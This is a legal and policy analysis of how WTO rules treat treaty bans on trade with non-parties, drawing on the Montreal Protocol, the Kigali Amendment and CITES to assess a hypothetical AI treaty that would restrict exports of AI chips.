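# Treaty Bans on Trade with Non-Parties and WTO Law: From the Montreal Protocol to a Possible AI Treaty

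## Why some treaties restrict trade with outsiders, and the trade rules they meet

A treaty ordinarily binds only the states that have accepted its obligations, which are called its parties. A few treaties require their parties to stop or restrict trade in certain goods with non-parties, meaning all other states. Such a restriction is called a non-party measure. The best known of these treaties is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and bans trade in them with non-parties.

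A treaty on advanced AI might well need a ban on trade with non-parties. Training and running the largest models takes great numbers of specialised processors (AI chips), which few countries can make, so states that agreed to limit the technology could also agree to refuse to sell these chips to states outside the treaty. But nearly all states belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members have promised not to ban exports and not to favour one member over another. A refusal to sell looks like a breach of both promises. Whether it is still lawful depends on the exceptions to those promises, and no WTO tribunal has yet applied those exceptions to a major environmental treaty's restrictions on trade with non-parties.

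### What the restrictions are for

If a group of states stops making something that people still want to buy, factories elsewhere can make it instead. *Why Trade Matters in the Plastic–Pollution Treaty Negotiations*, by Baršauskaitė and Damodaran, describes a country that bans primary plastic production, after which the industry moves to a neighbouring country and consumers import the plastic they used to make at home. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators had the same worry, so they banned imports of ozone-depleting substances from non-parties. A company that moved its plant to a non-party could then no longer sell those substances back to the parties. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) found very few documented cases of such moves, which it credited to the treaty's wide membership and other incentives as well as the trade ban.

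An export ban on AI chips would withhold equipment from non-parties to try to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model in an unregulated data centre abroad. It would work only as long as non-parties could not make equivalent chips or buy them elsewhere.

Free riding is a separate complaint, about fairness as much as effectiveness. No country can be excluded from the benefits of an intact ozone layer, so a non-party enjoyed the protection that others paid for and could also expand the industry they were closing down. A trade ban cannot take away the environmental benefit, but it can take away much of the commercial advantage by shrinking the non-party's export market and the supply it can import.

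The remaining purpose is to get more countries to join. Parties to the Montreal Protocol gave up the chemicals in stages, while non-parties stood to lose their foreign supply outright, so countries that depended on imports were worse off outside the treaty. According to the OECD, this pressure grows as countries join, because each new party leaves fewer non-parties that can still trade with one another. The pressure is weakest on large economies that can supply themselves. The trade ban alone did not persuade India and China, which made their membership conditional on financial help.

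These purposes overlap, since a treaty that everyone has joined leaves nowhere to relocate to and nobody to ride free. They differ in how they would treat a state that applies the treaty's controls without joining. A ban meant to increase membership would cover that state, but a ban meant to stop relocation would have no reason to. The Montreal Protocol's drafters chose the narrower ban. The WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol* explains that the ban does not apply where the parties find a non-party to be in compliance. Such a rule is called a compliance exemption, and much of the later legal argument depends on whether a treaty has one.

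### Required, permitted and unilateral measures

The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to stop selling controlled chemicals to non-parties. Other treaty provisions leave the choice to each government. For example, CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, permits its parties to adopt stricter domestic rules than the treaty requires. A government may also restrict trade without relying on any treaty.

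American controls on AI chips belong in that last group. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022. In January 2025 it sorted every country into three tiers, with eighteen close allies at the top and twenty-three arms-embargoed states at the bottom, as Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) recounts. No other state had negotiated its place in the ranking, but a country in the middle tier could double its quota by agreeing to align its export controls with American standards. A state acting alone can therefore also use trade restrictions to recruit others to its rules. The Trump administration rescinded the scheme in May 2025.

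Trade lawyers have long been more suspicious of unilateral measures than of those taken under a treaty. In 1991 a panel under the WTO's predecessor considered an American embargo on tuna from countries that did not meet American standards for protecting dolphins. It reasoned that if such embargoes were lawful, any country could shut out another's goods merely because the other had different environmental, health or social policies. The governments concerned never adopted the report, so it had no binding force. In a 1998 case about shrimp and sea turtles, the United States lost again because it had given Caribbean suppliers help and time that it did not give to Asian ones. But the WTO's Appellate Body also stressed that governments should act together, including through treaties, to protect the environment. An introductory WTO guide, archived in 2009, reports that members of the WTO's environment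 committee likewise prefer using an environmental agreement to having one country try to change another's policies by itself.

The preference's legal weight is uncertain. The WTO's main agreement on goods does not distinguish between required, permitted and unilateral measures. The WTO (2002) compilation of seven years of members' proposals on environmental treaties includes one to add such a distinction, with different treatment for measures that a treaty mandates and for measures aimed at non-parties, but members never adopted it. In 1997 the OECD thought it possible that a panel would presume a treaty-based measure to be valid and necessary unless the complaining state rebutted the presumption, but this is still a guess. The safer reading is that a treaty requirement is evidence of good faith, because a ban that many governments negotiated openly is harder to dismiss as protectionism than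 one that a single government wrote.

### The WTO and five of its rules

The WTO, a Geneva-based organisation of governments that opened in January 1995, administers a set of trade agreements and settles disputes about them. The two most relevant here are the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods and dates from 1947, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). The WTO had 166 members in March 2026, according to Fibre2Fashion's *Total number of TFA ratifications stands at 162* (2026). A few states remain outside, including Ethiopia, which the WTO (2026) reported in November was still negotiating its entry. A separate customs territory, meaning one that runs its own external trade policy, can also join, as Taiwan and Hong Kong have. Only members can bring complaints, and only against other members, not against companies or a treaty as such.

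Five articles of the GATT recur throughout the argument.

Article I contains the most-favoured-nation rule. A member that grants an advantage to a product coming from or going to any country must immediately and unconditionally grant the same advantage to like products coming from or going to all other WTO members. Because the rule covers exports as well as imports, permission to buy chips counts as an advantage.

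Article XI deals with quantitative restrictions, which are bans, quotas and licence requirements. Members may tax imports and exports but may not prohibit or restrict them by other means, with a few exceptions, such as those for some farm products.

Under Article XIII, a member that restricts trade must do so evenly. It may not ban exports of a product to another member unless it similarly restricts exports of the like product to all other countries.

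Article XX lists general exceptions, which permit measures that would otherwise be unlawful. They cover, among others, measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health" and measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources. The article's opening paragraph, which lawyers call the chapeau, adds that a member must not apply such a measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or as a disguised restriction on trade.

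Article XXI, the security exception, has no chapeau. It lets a member take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, but only if the action relates to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or is taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations. It also covers action under the United Nations Charter to maintain international peace and security.

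### The order of a legal test

A WTO panel, the tribunal that first hears a dispute, begins by asking whether the measure breaches an obligation. If it finds a breach, it then asks whether an exception excuses it. Under Article XX, the panel first checks whether the measure fits one of the listed aims, and if so turns to the chapeau.

The complaining member must prove the breach, and the member that restricted trade must then prove its defence. This follows from a 1997 case about American limits on wool shirts from India, in which the Appellate Body held that whoever asserts a claim or a defence must prove it.

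This allocation of the burden matters a lot for a non-party measure, because the complainant can easily meet its burden at the first stage. The OECD gives the example of methyl chloroform, an ozone-depleting solvent. Country A, a party to the relevant ozone rules, bans imports of the solvent from country B, a non-party, but still lets other parties sell it in A. B can argue that A has breached Article I by giving the other parties an advantage (the right to sell there), Article XI by imposing a ban, and Article XIII by applying the ban unevenly. The facts are hardly in dispute, since A's own regulations set them out. The outcome then depends almost entirely on the exceptions, where A carries the burden.

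Writers who don't separate the two stages can seem to disagree more than they do. Baršauskaitė and Damodaran write that WTO law prevents discrimination based on membership in an environmental agreement, so parties to a plastics treaty would have to treat exports from all countries equally. *WTO consistency compatibility with Plastics Treaty* (2023), a briefing for the same negotiations, says the opposite, that WTO principles do not stop states from prohibiting, restricting or conditioning trade in the treaty. The first statement is right about Articles I and XIII but leaves out the exceptions, which could change how a case would end. The second is too strong if it means that any such restriction would be lawful, because a member relying on an exception still has to meet its terms.

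### A record without a ruling

Governments have tolerated this apparent conflict for more than three decades, and no tribunal has resolved it. At least 15 environmental treaties in force contain trade controls, according to TESS's *Trade-Related Considerations in the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (2025), a briefing note from a Geneva forum on trade and the environment. The WTO's database lists almost 2,000 national measures that carry out such treaties. TESS reported that, as of August 2025, no trade measure taken under these treaties had been found contrary to WTO rules.

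No WTO panel has examined a trade measure taken under an environmental agreement, so the lack of a ruling against one does not show that such measures are lawful. The WTO's guide says that nobody had challenged one by the time it was written. It places the main uncertainty in cases where a government invokes an environmental agreement against a country that has not signed it. Two parties to a treaty can take a dispute to the treaty's own procedures, but a non-party can only go to the WTO.

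Many states could have brought a complaint. The Montreal Protocol's parties treat a state that has not ratified an amendment as a non-party for the chemicals that amendment added, and in 1997, when 163 states had ratified the Protocol, only 72 had ratified its Copenhagen Amendment. The closest thing to a test case was a dispute over Chile's measures to conserve swordfish, which the European Union challenged around 2000. Eckersley's *The WTO and Multilateral Environmental Agreements* recounts that the EU turned to the WTO and Chile to the international tribunal for the law of the sea. They settled before any panel heard the case (IISD 2003). Even a ruling would have been of limited use, because Chile had acted under its own fisheries law and no treaty had required it to exclude anyone.

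About ten disputes over other environmental measures had been decided by 2020, and they give some guidance. According to the WTO (2020), adjudicators did not question the aim of the measure in any of them. The governments that lost had treated foreign producers, or some countries, worse than their stated aim could explain. If that pattern holds, a complaint against a ban on trade with non-parties would focus on whom the ban covers and whom it exempts.

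WTO members have not settled the matter by agreement either. Ministers meeting at Doha in 2001 opened negotiations on how WTO rules relate to trade obligations in environmental treaties, but they limited the talks to relations among a treaty's own parties and expressly preserved the WTO rights of everyone else. No tribunal has ever upheld the objection that such trade measures violate WTO rules, but it can still influence negotiations. Opponents of trade measures in the plastics treaty have argued that they would conflict with WTO agreements, according to the energy research institute IEEFA. It reports that a small group of countries, including Iran, India and Russia, helped keep such measures out of a draft released in December 2024.

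No panel has applied the GATT to controls on AI chips either, as Völkerrechtsblog noted in June 2026. The legality of restricting trade with non-parties to an AI treaty therefore depends on the wording of the GATT's exceptions, rulings on other kinds of restriction, and what governments have tolerated.

To test the argument, suppose an AI treaty bans its parties from exporting AI chips, chip-making equipment, large-scale cloud computing or the weights of covered models to any non-party, starting 12 months after the treaty enters into force. (Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model and lets whoever holds it run the model.) Three WTO members outside the treaty object. State A has no AI controls. State B has controls equivalent to the treaty's but has not joined. Territory C wants to join but cannot, because few governments recognise it as a state.

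## The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties

The closest model for the example clause is Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, under which parties have restricted trade with non-parties since 1990. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, publishes both *Article 4* as governments adopted it in 1987 and *Article 4* as it stands now, after five amendments. The 1987 text dealt mostly with what parties could buy from non-parties. A general ban on selling to them, which an AI treaty would need, came later.

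### What parties may not trade

The Protocol caps how much of each controlled chemical a party may produce and consume, and lowers the caps in steps. Article 4 also restricts trade with non-parties, and the restrictions are weaker for goods less closely connected to the chemicals.

The protocol bans parties from trading the controlled chemicals with non-parties. The 1987 treaty controlled five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), common in refrigerators, aerosols and foams, and three halons, common in fire extinguishers. When the parties later brought other chemicals into the treaty, they added matching trade bans.

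| Chemicals | Typical use | Imports from non-parties banned | Exports to non-parties banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs and halons | Cooling, aerosols, fire extinguishers | January 1990 | January 1993 |
| Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | Solvents, raw material for CFCs | August 1993 | August 1993 |
| HCFCs | Replacement for CFCs | January 2004 | January 2004 |
| HFCs | Replacement for CFCs and HCFCs | January 2033 | January 2033 |

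The parties were slow to extend the trade bans to HCFCs (hydrochlorofluorocarbons), which do at most about a ninth as much damage to ozone as the standard CFC. They commissioned a study of the extension in 1993, in *Decision V/20*, and the bans began more than ten years later.

For products that contain the chemicals, Article 4 restricts only imports. The parties had three years to draw up a list of these products. According to the OECD, the list has six categories: vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation panels, and the part-made plastics called pre-polymers. It took effect in May 1992, and any party that had not objected to it then had a year to stop importing those goods from non-parties. The parties never drew up lists for the chemicals they added later. Those chemicals were due to be phased out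 before a product ban could start, and the main producers had joined the protocol by then, so the parties thought the benefit to the ozone layer would not justify the effort.

A far larger group of products, from circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents to flash-frozen food, were made with the chemicals but did not contain them. Article 4 required the parties to determine within five years whether they could ban these as well. Their technical panel reported in 1993 that laboratories could detect traces of the chemicals in some goods, at great expense, but not in others, such as electronics. The parties followed the panel's advice and concluded in *Decision V/17* that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage, but asked the panel to keep the question under review.

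The duties on technology are even weaker. Each party undertakes to "discourage" exports to non-parties of technology for making and using the chemicals. It must also not give new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance to exports that would help a non-party produce them. Neither duty applies to technology for recycling, destroying or replacing the chemicals.

The example clause bans exports of chip-making equipment as firmly as exports of chips. The Protocol's parties promised only to discourage the equivalent trade, so Article 4 is no precedent for a ban on equipment exports. The clause also does not restrict imports. A company could train a model in State A on chips it already owns and sell access to customers in countries that have joined the treaty, which is the kind of relocation that the Protocol's drafters used import bans to prevent. A ban on importing that access would face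 the problem that the Protocol's parties could not solve in 1993, because a customer cannot tell from a model's answers which chips were used to train it.

### Compliant non-parties and partial members

Under the compliance exemption in paragraph 8 of Article 4, parties may trade with a non-party if it has submitted data showing that it fully complies with the Protocol's limits on production and consumption and with Article 4 itself, and if a meeting of the parties determines that it does.

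State B, with its equivalent controls, would seem to be the obvious beneficiary of a similar clause, but the wording has several catches.

The parties make the determination, and even a favourable one means only that they "may" permit the trade, so the non-party gains no right to buy or sell. Compliance with Article 4 also requires the non-party to refuse to trade with other non-parties. If an AI treaty copied this rule, State B could regulate its own laboratories perfectly and still fail the test by selling chips to State A. The exemption covers only the bans on trade in chemicals and products. The parties' duties to discourage technology exports and withhold subsidies still apply to trade with every non-party, including those that comply.

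Paragraph 8 also holds a non-party to the standard limits and does not mention the ten extra years that the 1987 treaty gave to developing-country parties. On a literal reading, a developing country outside the treaty had to cut faster than one inside it to keep its trade. Finally, the exemption is for a "State", which is a problem for Territory C, as it was for Taiwan.

Under paragraph 9, which was not in the 1987 text, a state counts as a non-party for a given chemical if it has not accepted the controls in effect for that chemical. A state can therefore be a non-party for some chemicals and a party for the rest.

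Kazakhstan was in this position in 2010. It was the only party outside the developing-country group that had not ratified the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992, which added HCFCs to the treaty. In *Decision XXII/17* the parties noted that this prevented Kazakhstan from trading with them in ozone-depleting substances, particularly HCFCs, and urged it to ratify every amendment so that it could do so. Kazakhstan could not challenge its exclusion under WTO law because it joined the WTO only in 2015. By then the dispute would have been moot, since the Protocol's first four amendments had reached universal ratification in 2014, according to the WTO.

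Developing countries had longer to ratify before they lost any trade in HCFCs, because paragraph 9 refers to controls "in effect" and the HCFC controls took effect later for them than for richer countries. The parties first agreed that no developing country would count as a non-party for HCFCs until 2016. *Decision XX/9* changed the date to 1 January 2013, after the parties had brought the controls forward.

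As that date approached, seven developing countries (Bahrain, Bolivia, Chad, Ecuador, Haiti, Kenya and Nicaragua) told the Secretariat that they were still ratifying the Beijing Amendment of 1999, which also controls HCFCs. In *Decision XXIV/2*, the parties found from data the seven had already reported that all of them met the amendment's controls. They exempted the seven under paragraph 8, with effect from 1 January 2013 until the end of the next annual meeting.

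The same decision gave other developing countries a quicker way to avoid non-party status until that meeting. By 31 March 2013, a government had to declare that it intended to ratify as soon as possible, certify its compliance and submit its data. Any state that wanted a longer exemption had to apply each year. The Protocol's Implementation Committee, a group of ten parties that reviews compliance, would then examine the state's data and make a recommendation.

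All seven countries belonged to the WTO, so the exemption also removed seven potential complainants. But it was an interim measure for states that were preparing to join. The seven had said that they would ratify, and the quicker route required other states to say the same. Paragraph 8 and the procedure for yearly applications require no such commitment. Still, the episode is weak evidence of how parties would treat a state like B if it met the controls but never intended to join.

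### What the negotiators thought of the GATT

The Protocol's drafters knew that the ban might conflict with trade law. In February 1987, seven months before governments adopted the treaty, the negotiators meeting in Vienna had a sub-group examine the question. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) sets out the sub-group's conclusions.

The sub-group provisionally thought that the GATT would permit discrimination between parties and non-parties under Article XX(b), the exception for protecting life and health. It thought Article XX(g), on conserving exhaustible natural resources, might also cover it. Both conclusions depended on governments clearly demonstrating that the measures were not arbitrary or unjustifiable, a condition that resembles the one in Article XX's chapeau.

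Several experts went further. They argued that there would be no discrimination if the restrictions exempted non-parties that could show full compliance with the treaty's controls, because countries would then be treated according to what they did about CFCs rather than whether they had signed. In the draft text that the sub-group passed on, this exemption was still in square brackets, which usually mean that negotiators have not agreed. Governments kept the idea, and it became paragraph 8.

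On the sub-group's view, a party that bans the trade has discriminated and must prove its defence. If the experts were right, the discrimination complaint would fail at the start, but the party would still need an exception because GATT Article XI prohibits import and export bans whether or not they discriminate.

Their argument also assumes that parties and non-parties face the same test, but in practice they have not. Russia, a party, was breaking the Protocol's limits in 1996, and the other parties expected it to do so again in 1997. They did not cut off its trade. According to the OECD, the parties mainly concluded that international funds should look favourably on helping Russia and two other parties in general breach to comply. A non-party with Russia's record would have had no claim to an exemption. The parties narrowed the gap in 1997, when they agreed that a party still producing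 a chemical after its phase-out date must stop exporting used and recycled supplies of it. But a complainant could fairly say that the Protocol treated parties more leniently than non-parties that behaved the same way.

The 1987 opinion is useful evidence that the drafters took the GATT seriously and shaped the treaty with it in mind, but it is not legal authority. It was the provisional view of a group of experts in a draft report, and it predates the 1991 tuna dispute and all WTO case law on Article XX.

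It also has a gap on exports to non-parties, where guidance would be most useful for an AI treaty. The sub-group agreed only that the question "deserved further deliberation". Its draft article would have banned imports of the chemicals from non-parties, but not exports of the chemicals to them. For exports of technology, the draft gave "ban", "restrict" and "discourage" as bracketed alternatives, and governments later chose "discourage", the weakest of the three.

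Import bans and export bans need different justifications. A party that bans imports decides what may enter its own market, while a party that bans exports withholds goods from people in another country and has to explain how this protects life or health. The explanation is fairly easy for CFCs, since a tonne does the same harm to the ozone layer wherever it is released. A state that banned exports of AI chips would have to show that their use abroad creates a danger of comparable reach.

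### How the export ban grew

The treaty adopted in September 1987 banned developing-country parties from exporting the controlled chemicals to non-parties, starting on 1 January 1993. The ban did not apply to richer parties, which made most of the world's CFCs.

They faced an accounting rule instead. The Protocol defines a country's consumption as its production plus its imports minus its exports. From 1993, parties could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. A country that made 100 tonnes, imported nothing and sold 20 tonnes to a non-party had a consumption of 80 tonnes before 1993 and 100 tonnes afterwards, even though its domestic use had not changed. If its cap was 80 tonnes, it had to stop selling to the non-party or cut 20 tonnes elsewhere. The rule gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customers to join, since they could still subtract sales to parties.

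The protocol probably imposed a separate ban on developing countries because the accounting rule would not have restrained them. Their caps did not apply for another ten years, so without the ban they could have supplied non-parties freely until then.

Amendments agreed in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992 replaced this arrangement with an outright export ban for all parties. The compliance exemption, which now covers trade in both directions, covered only imports in the 1987 text, so a developing-country party could not have sold CFCs even to a fully compliant non-party. An AI treaty modelled on the Protocol should therefore follow the amended version, because the original exemption would not help State B, which complains only about exports.

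The accounting rule may be worth copying on its own. An AI treaty that capped each party's computing power could count chips sold to non-parties against the seller's cap. This would discourage the exports without prohibiting them, but it might still violate the most-favoured-nation rule by penalising sales to some WTO members and not others.

### The HFC ban due in 2033

The next ban concerns hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which industry adopted to replace CFCs and HCFCs. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but some are greenhouse gases thousands of times as potent as carbon dioxide. Governments agreed to reduce them in the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

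Most of the amendment has been in force since 2019, but its trade provisions take effect later. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), the British government's edition of the text, gives 1 January 2033 as the date on which parties must ban imports of HFCs from non-parties and exports to them. The ban needed at least seventy ratifications, which the amendment received long ago.

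The delay has a legal advantage. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) explains that limits on HFCs began in 2019 for developed countries and in 2024 for one group of developing countries, and will begin in 2028 for the other. By 2033 every party will have had limits for at least four years, so no non-party will be able to complain that it is losing trade because it lacks controls that comparable parties do not yet have to apply. The example clause, with its 12 months, leaves much less time to ensure this kind of fairness.

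The Kigali Amendment had 169 ratifications at the end of October 2025 (Ozone Secretariat, *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment*, 2025) and 173 by July 2026 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026). By 18 November, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it (allAfrica, *Rwanda*, 2026). China, India and the United States have all ratified.

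That left 22 outside, at least 13 of which are WTO members: Afghanistan, Antigua and Barbuda, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Dominica, Guyana, Jamaica, Kazakhstan, Myanmar, Qatar, Suriname, Timor-Leste, Ukraine and Yemen. The others are Algeria, Equatorial Guinea, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Monaco, the State of Palestine, Sudan and Uzbekistan. Kazakhstan was also outside an earlier amendment, but it now belongs to the WTO and could bring a complaint there.

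At the past year's pace, the last of the thirteen countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would ratify around the start of 2030. That projection is probably too optimistic, because several of them are at war or have barely functioning governments, and some could still be outside in 2033. The Beijing Amendment took about fifteen years to reach universal ratification, and by 2033 the Kigali Amendment will have had just over sixteen.

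A state that missed the date could still seek an exemption under paragraph 8 without resorting to litigation. All 22 states are parties to the Protocol itself, so they attend the meetings that grant these exemptions. To qualify, they would need to meet the HFC limits and volunteer their data, since only parties to the amendment must report on HFCs. States outside an AI treaty would have no place at its meetings unless the drafters provided for one.

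The 2033 ban is also narrower than its predecessors, because Article 4 has no provision for banning products that contain HFCs or are made with them. An air-conditioner factory in a non-party could keep selling to the parties, although it could no longer buy HFCs from them. If one of the thirteen did sue, a panel would therefore be reviewing a fairly modest measure with a long notice period and a compliance exemption. That would be about as favourable a first test as defenders of such bans could hope for, and a win for them might be weak evidence of how a panel would treat a broad ban on chips.

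### Whether the ban brought countries in

South Korea is the best evidence that the trade restrictions increased membership. Its factories made 36 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals the country used in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, so Korea could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates put the cost of switching to substitutes well above the aid it could expect. But its electronics industry, which exported $13.5 billion of goods in 1989, depended on American and European customers, and the Protocol threatened that trade. Korea joined in 1992.

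The OECD reported in a 1997 study that many commentators saw a clear effect of the trade restrictions on several countries' decisions to join the Protocol. It also listed six other reasons for joining, including public concern about the ozone layer, financial and technical help, the ten-year grace period, and signals from multinational companies that they were abandoning the chemicals anyway. Nobody has been able to determine how much each of these contributed.

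The threat to Korean electronics came largely from the possible ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which the parties abandoned in 1993, a year after Korea joined. If trade pressure persuaded Korea to join, much of that pressure came from a measure that never took effect and that customs officers could not have enforced. This suggests that a threat can work before anyone knows whether it is practical. It also makes the case harder to repeat, because a government that had read the technical panel's report would have had less to fear.

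Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990, even though the treaty already had its trade provisions and grace period. India and China, which together had nearly 40 per cent of the world's population and expected their use of refrigerators to grow fast, held out for financial help. In June 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. They budgeted $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and assessed another $80 million to cover the accession of India and China. Membership then rose quickly.

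The timing makes it hard to credit money alone for bringing countries into the treaty. The import ban began only in January 1990 and the export ban in 1993, so the trade restrictions started to hurt non-parties at about the time that the money appeared. The OECD judges that the Fund was critical in bringing in India and China, and that once they were in, the trade restrictions made joining the better choice for practically everyone else. That seems right, though it rests on the order of events, not on a comparison with a treaty that had only one of the two.

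Joining also did not require immediate cuts. The grace period allowed China's use of the main CFCs and halons to nearly double between 1986 and 1994, and India's to almost treble. The payments have never stopped. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the Fund for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million of new money, the Ozone Secretariat reported.

An invented example shows why the restrictions and the money might work better together. Suppose there are ten countries of equal size, and each earns $10 million a year from trading the controlled goods with each of the other nine. The treaty requires controls that cost each party $50 million a year, and it bans parties from trading these goods with non-parties.

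A country that stays out loses $10 million for every other country that has joined. A country that joins pays for the controls and also loses $10 million for every country still outside. The last column is for the case where a fund pays $40 million of the cost of the controls.

| Other countries already in | Annual cost of staying out | Annual cost of joining | Cost of joining with aid |
|---|---|---|---|
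| 3 | $30 million | $110 million | $70 million |
| 5 | $50 million | $90 million | $50 million |
| 6 | $60 million | $80 million | $40 million |
| 7 | $70 million | $70 million | $30 million |
| 8 | $80 million | $60 million | $20 million |

Each new member raises the cost of staying out by $10 million and lowers the cost of joining by $10 million, a shift of $20 million in favor of joining. Without aid, a country is better off joining only when eight of the other nine are already in, and a treaty seems unlikely to get that far. Aid lowers that number to six. The fund is needed to bring in the early members, and after that the trade ban provides more of the incentive to join.

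Now suppose that one of the ten countries makes nearly everything it needs, and that its trade with each of the others is worth only $2 million a year. Even if all nine others join, staying out costs it $18 million a year, while joining costs $50 million. The trade ban alone won't persuade it to join, but $40 million of aid will, because that cuts the cost of joining to $10 million. India and China were in a roughly similar position.

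The pressure from a ban on chip trade would depend more on which states joined an AI treaty than on how many, because only a handful make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. If all of those states joined, a non-party would lose nearly all its supply at once, even if most countries were still outside the treaty. If a single major producer stayed out, it could sell to every other non-party, and having many members with no chip industry would put little pressure on anyone.

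## How CITES, the Basel Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention treat non-parties

The Montreal Protocol's parties can exempt a non-party from their trade ban only by jointly deciding that it complies with the protocol. CITES instead lets a party trade with a non-party whose officials issue documents comparable to CITES permits. The Basel Convention bans trade in hazardous waste with non-parties unless a separate agreement provides equivalent safeguards. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no exemption for a whole country, but its trade bans cover only chemicals that industry does not make in large quantities.

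### Permits for endangered species

Governments adopted CITES in 1973, and it now covers more than 38,000 species of animals and plants. The treaty sorts them into three appendices, as Flensborg explains in *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora*, a chapter in a 2023 WTO volume on export controls. Appendix I lists species in danger of extinction, about 3 per cent of the total, and parties generally prohibit commercial trade in them. Appendix II, with about 97 per cent, lists species that unregulated trade could endanger. Appendix III lists a small number of species that a country protects at home and wants other countries to help protect.

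Nearly all lawful commercial trade under CITES is in Appendix II species. To export the skins of a snake in that appendix, a company must prove that hunters took the snakes legally. A scientific body chosen by its government must also find that the hunting does not threaten the snake's survival in the wild. A separate national office, the management authority, may then issue an export permit valid for up to six months. Customs officers in the importing country may clear the skins only if the permit is still valid when the skins arrive. For an Appendix I species, the importing country must issue a permit as well.

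A non-party has no CITES management authority and cannot issue a CITES permit. Under Article X, any party "may" therefore accept "comparable documentation" from the non-party's own authorities if it "substantially conforms" with the treaty's requirements for permits (CITES 1973). The rule applies to both imports and exports, and each party is free to refuse the documentation.

CITES does not define "comparable", so its parties did so later in *Resolution Conf. 9.5 (Rev. CoP16)*. They recommended accepting a non-party's permit only if it carries the name, stamp and signature of a competent authority, identifies the species and certifies where the specimen came from. For exports of Appendix I and II species, the permit must also certify that a scientific institution has found no harm to the species and that the specimen was obtained legally under the exporting state's laws. The non-party must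 have sent the secretariat details of its authorities within the past two years, unless the secretariat has newer information. A government with no working wildlife office could not meet these conditions.

The parties are stricter about Appendix I. They recommend trading wild specimens with a non-party only in special cases that benefit the species' conservation or the animal's welfare, and only after consulting the secretariat. For animals bred in captivity, an import from a non-party needs the secretariat's favourable advice. The parties are cautious because, according to the resolution, illegal traders seem to avoid parties and seek routes through non-parties. For the same reason, the resolution's rules also cover goods in transit through a party's territory.

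Under US regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, when a buyer in a country outside CITES imports an Appendix I specimen, that country's document must certify that the purpose of the import will not harm the species. The buyer's government thus has to vouch for what will happen to the goods after the sale. An AI treaty would need the same assurance from a non-party government whose companies buy chips.

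State B could probably meet such a requirement. Its controls are equivalent to the treaty's, so it presumably has a regulator who could certify that a data centre follows them. State A has no AI controls, so nobody there could honestly sign such a certificate. But a CITES permit mostly certifies things that have already happened. An official can ask who killed a snake, and where, before signing. A certificate for AI chips would be a prediction about several years of use, and would be much less useful unless somebody could check it later.

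A permit system can still conflict with the GATT. New Zealand's *Negotiations under Paragraph 31(i) of the Doha Ministerial Declaration* (2002), a paper for the WTO's talks on environmental treaties, quotes a 1997 OECD study of CITES. According to the study, the permits could fall under Article XI's rule against quantitative restrictions whether a party applied them to other parties or to non-parties. They would then need an exception. CITES is in a good position to claim one, because a non-party that meets the same requirements as a party can sell the same goods. The OECD declined to speculate further, partly because most WTO members had ratified CITES. Wide ratification is a sensible reason to expect no legal challenge, but it is little indication of whether one would succeed.

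### Trade suspensions against CITES parties

Countries that have joined CITES can also face trade suspensions. The treaty's Standing Committee, a group of parties that oversees compliance between the full conferences, usually first recommends how a government can correct its failings. It may then recommend that all other parties suspend trade with that country, either in one species or in all species the treaty covers.

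About 30 parties were under such recommendations in 2023, according to Flensborg. A copy of the list published by Japan's trade ministry, METI, and dated 18 November 2025 has 34 countries. For most, the recommendation covered only particular species, such as emperor scorpions from Ghana. For eleven, it covered all trade or all commercial trade in listed species. Oman, one of the eleven, has since passed the legislation it lacked, and the secretariat lifted its suspension in May 2026 (CITES's *Withdrawal of a recommendation to suspend trade* (2026)). Of the other ten, seven belong to the WTO: Afghanistan, Comoros, Djibouti, Dominica, Grenada, Guinea and Liberia.

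These suspensions cut off a whole country, as non-party measures do, but they respond to what a particular government did or failed to do, not to the state's legal status. Comoros lost its commercial trade in May 2025 over inadequate legislation, after the secretariat had received no reply for 60 days (CITES, 2025). Afghanistan has been on the list since 2013 for not submitting annual reports. Each government knows the reason and can end the suspension by dealing with it, as Oman did.

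Under CITES, a non-party with good paperwork can therefore be better off than a party on the list. The reverse was true under the Montreal Protocol, where Russia, a party, kept its trade despite breaking the limits. A complainant would therefore find it harder to argue that CITES punishes countries for not joining than that the Montreal Protocol does.

A weakness of the system is selective enforcement. In 2023 just over 100 of the 184 parties had shown that their laws were adequate, so perhaps 80 had not. Yet only eight countries on the November 2025 list faced trade suspensions because of their legislation. A country's size may also affect enforcement. In November 2025 the secretariat recommended a temporary suspension affecting India, after several parties raised concerns about the number and origin of animals going to a private wildlife centre there. Most of the parties on the Standing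 Committee hesitated to support the recommendation, and it was dropped. A German conservationist who attended told reporters that political bargaining was to blame (Mongabay India's *CITES withdraws recommendation to suspend trade of endangered species to India* (2025)).

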